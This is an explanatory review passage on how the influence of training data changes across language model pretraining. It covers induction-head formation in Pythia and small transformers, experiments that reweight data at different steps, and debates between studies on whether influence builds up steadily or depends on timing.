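Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimated how leaving an example out of one training step would change the final model's loss. In a model with 410 million parameters, average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then gradually rose again. An example can therefore strongly affect the model midway through training but have little effect on the finished model.

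Methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's contributions over the training run, can hide changes in that example's influence. If an example lowers a query's loss by 0.5 early on and raises it by 0.5 later, its total is zero. Lee and colleagues accept that the total may still accurately measure the overall effect.

### Influence between tokens in Pythia models

Lee and colleagues sorted tokens by their role in the text and measured the average influence between the groups at many checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They used a normalised score, the correlation between two tokens' losses, which measures how closely the losses move together but not how large the effect is.

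Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, improved the model's predictions of closing ones, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Later, however, opening and closing brackets of the same type came to improve predictions of each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for round ones. The sign of an influence can therefore depend on how finely researchers divide the data and when they measure it.

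Tokens that completed an induction pattern began to have a more helpful influence on each other at about step 128. The effect grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. The early start is hard to attribute to induction heads, since Chen and colleagues found that the main induction head in a Pythia-14M model formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In ordinary text, many repeated pairs are common phrases, which a model can learn to predict without copying.

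A second experiment removed this ambiguity. Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size, saved it every 100 steps, and tested each saved version on strings of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. At one point in training, the correlation between losses on the second halves of different strings rose sharply, then peaked and levelled off. The correlation between losses on the first halves showed no such change. No two strings shared any tokens, so the only thing the second halves had in common was that the model could predict them by copying.

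### What a peak shows about structure

The peak is good evidence that the model had begun to use a shared mechanism to predict all the repeated strings, but it doesn't identify that mechanism. Lee and colleagues linked the peak to induction heads by measuring each head's attention separately, which required knowing what induction heads do.

The peak also gave no advance warning, because the heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective, because researchers choose the signal after seeing what the model learned.

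A sudden peak in influence also doesn't show that any component changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually, but their combined effect produced a sharp change in performance. A structure can also form without a peak if it barely changes the loss on the samples that researchers are tracking.

### Changing the data at different times

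Lee and colleagues tested whether influence could predict the best time to change the data. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction patterns by 4 during a single 500-step window. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
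| 2,000–2,500 | Little change in when they formed |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Earlier formation, as early as about step 5,000 |

Extra weight started to help at about the time induction tokens began to help each other more strongly in the unaltered model. This is the most direct evidence that the same kind of data can have different effects at different points in training. However, all the runs shared the same starting parameters and data order, so the exact timing may be specific to that model.

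The harm from early repetition is puzzling because the induction heads formed earlier than usual when Wang and Murfet gave strong induction patterns four times their normal weight throughout training. Extra repetition at the start evidently does no permanent damage if the repetition continues. Perhaps either the later repetition made up for the harm or the sudden return to normal weight disrupted learning.

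### Changes over a whole pretraining run

Evidence from larger models comes from Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, who studied 18 training runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured how far an example's training step moved the parameters towards their final values:

contribution = (distance to the final parameters before the step)² − (distance after it)²

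Literature was more prominent among the top contributors early in training, and science and technology became more prominent later. The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds.

The result depends on the destination, though. If a single parameter moves from 4 to 5 and ends training at 10, the step contributes 36 − 25 = 11. If the destination is instead an earlier checkpoint where the parameter was 3, the same step contributes 1 − 4 = −3. Nishida and colleagues found that using much earlier checkpoints as the destination gave markedly different rankings. The shift from literature to science also did not appear consistently when they measured influence on the loss for particular subjects. Their finding supports the general claim that the role of data changes during training, but it doesn't show that literature helps a model learn any particular ability early on.

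### Evenly spread passages and a changing influence

Chen and colleagues found that the passages most influential for an induction head were spread evenly over the period of training they studied. At first this seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that the influence of induction patterns changes greatly during training.

The two results concern different questions. The algorithm Chen and colleagues published scores every passage with a single set of model parameters, so a passage's score depends on its text, not on when the model trained on it. In a well-shuffled corpus, repetitive passages appear at about the same rate throughout training, so their scores would be spread evenly even if timing mattered a great deal. Lee and colleagues instead kept the text fixed and changed the checkpoint.

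Chen and colleagues also found that influential passages from different parts of the period were interchangeable. However, they put all the passages into steps 1,400 to 1,500, so they did not vary when the model trained on them.

The interpretations are harder to reconcile. If induction heads form by steady accumulation, as Chen and colleagues propose, repetition early in training should contribute as much as repetition later. But in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, early repetition delayed the heads or stopped them from forming properly.

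Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, also found a pattern that simple accumulation doesn't explain. The number of training steps before the heads begin to form follows

steps ≈ e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)

Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens, so they do not appear at a fixed number of tokens. More repetition in the data made the heads' scores rise faster once the rise had started, but had no statistically significant effect on when it started. However, the correlation between repetition and the starting point was −0.64, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect.

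A likely explanation is that repetition can teach an induction head only after the model has formed a previous-token head, which the induction head needs to find its match. In the smallest model that Chen and colleagues studied, the previous-token head formed first. They also sped up the induction head's formation by inserting their extra copies at step 900, shortly before its score began to climb, which is consistent with a critical period. Accumulation could then describe training fairly once the previous-token head is in place, but not from the start.
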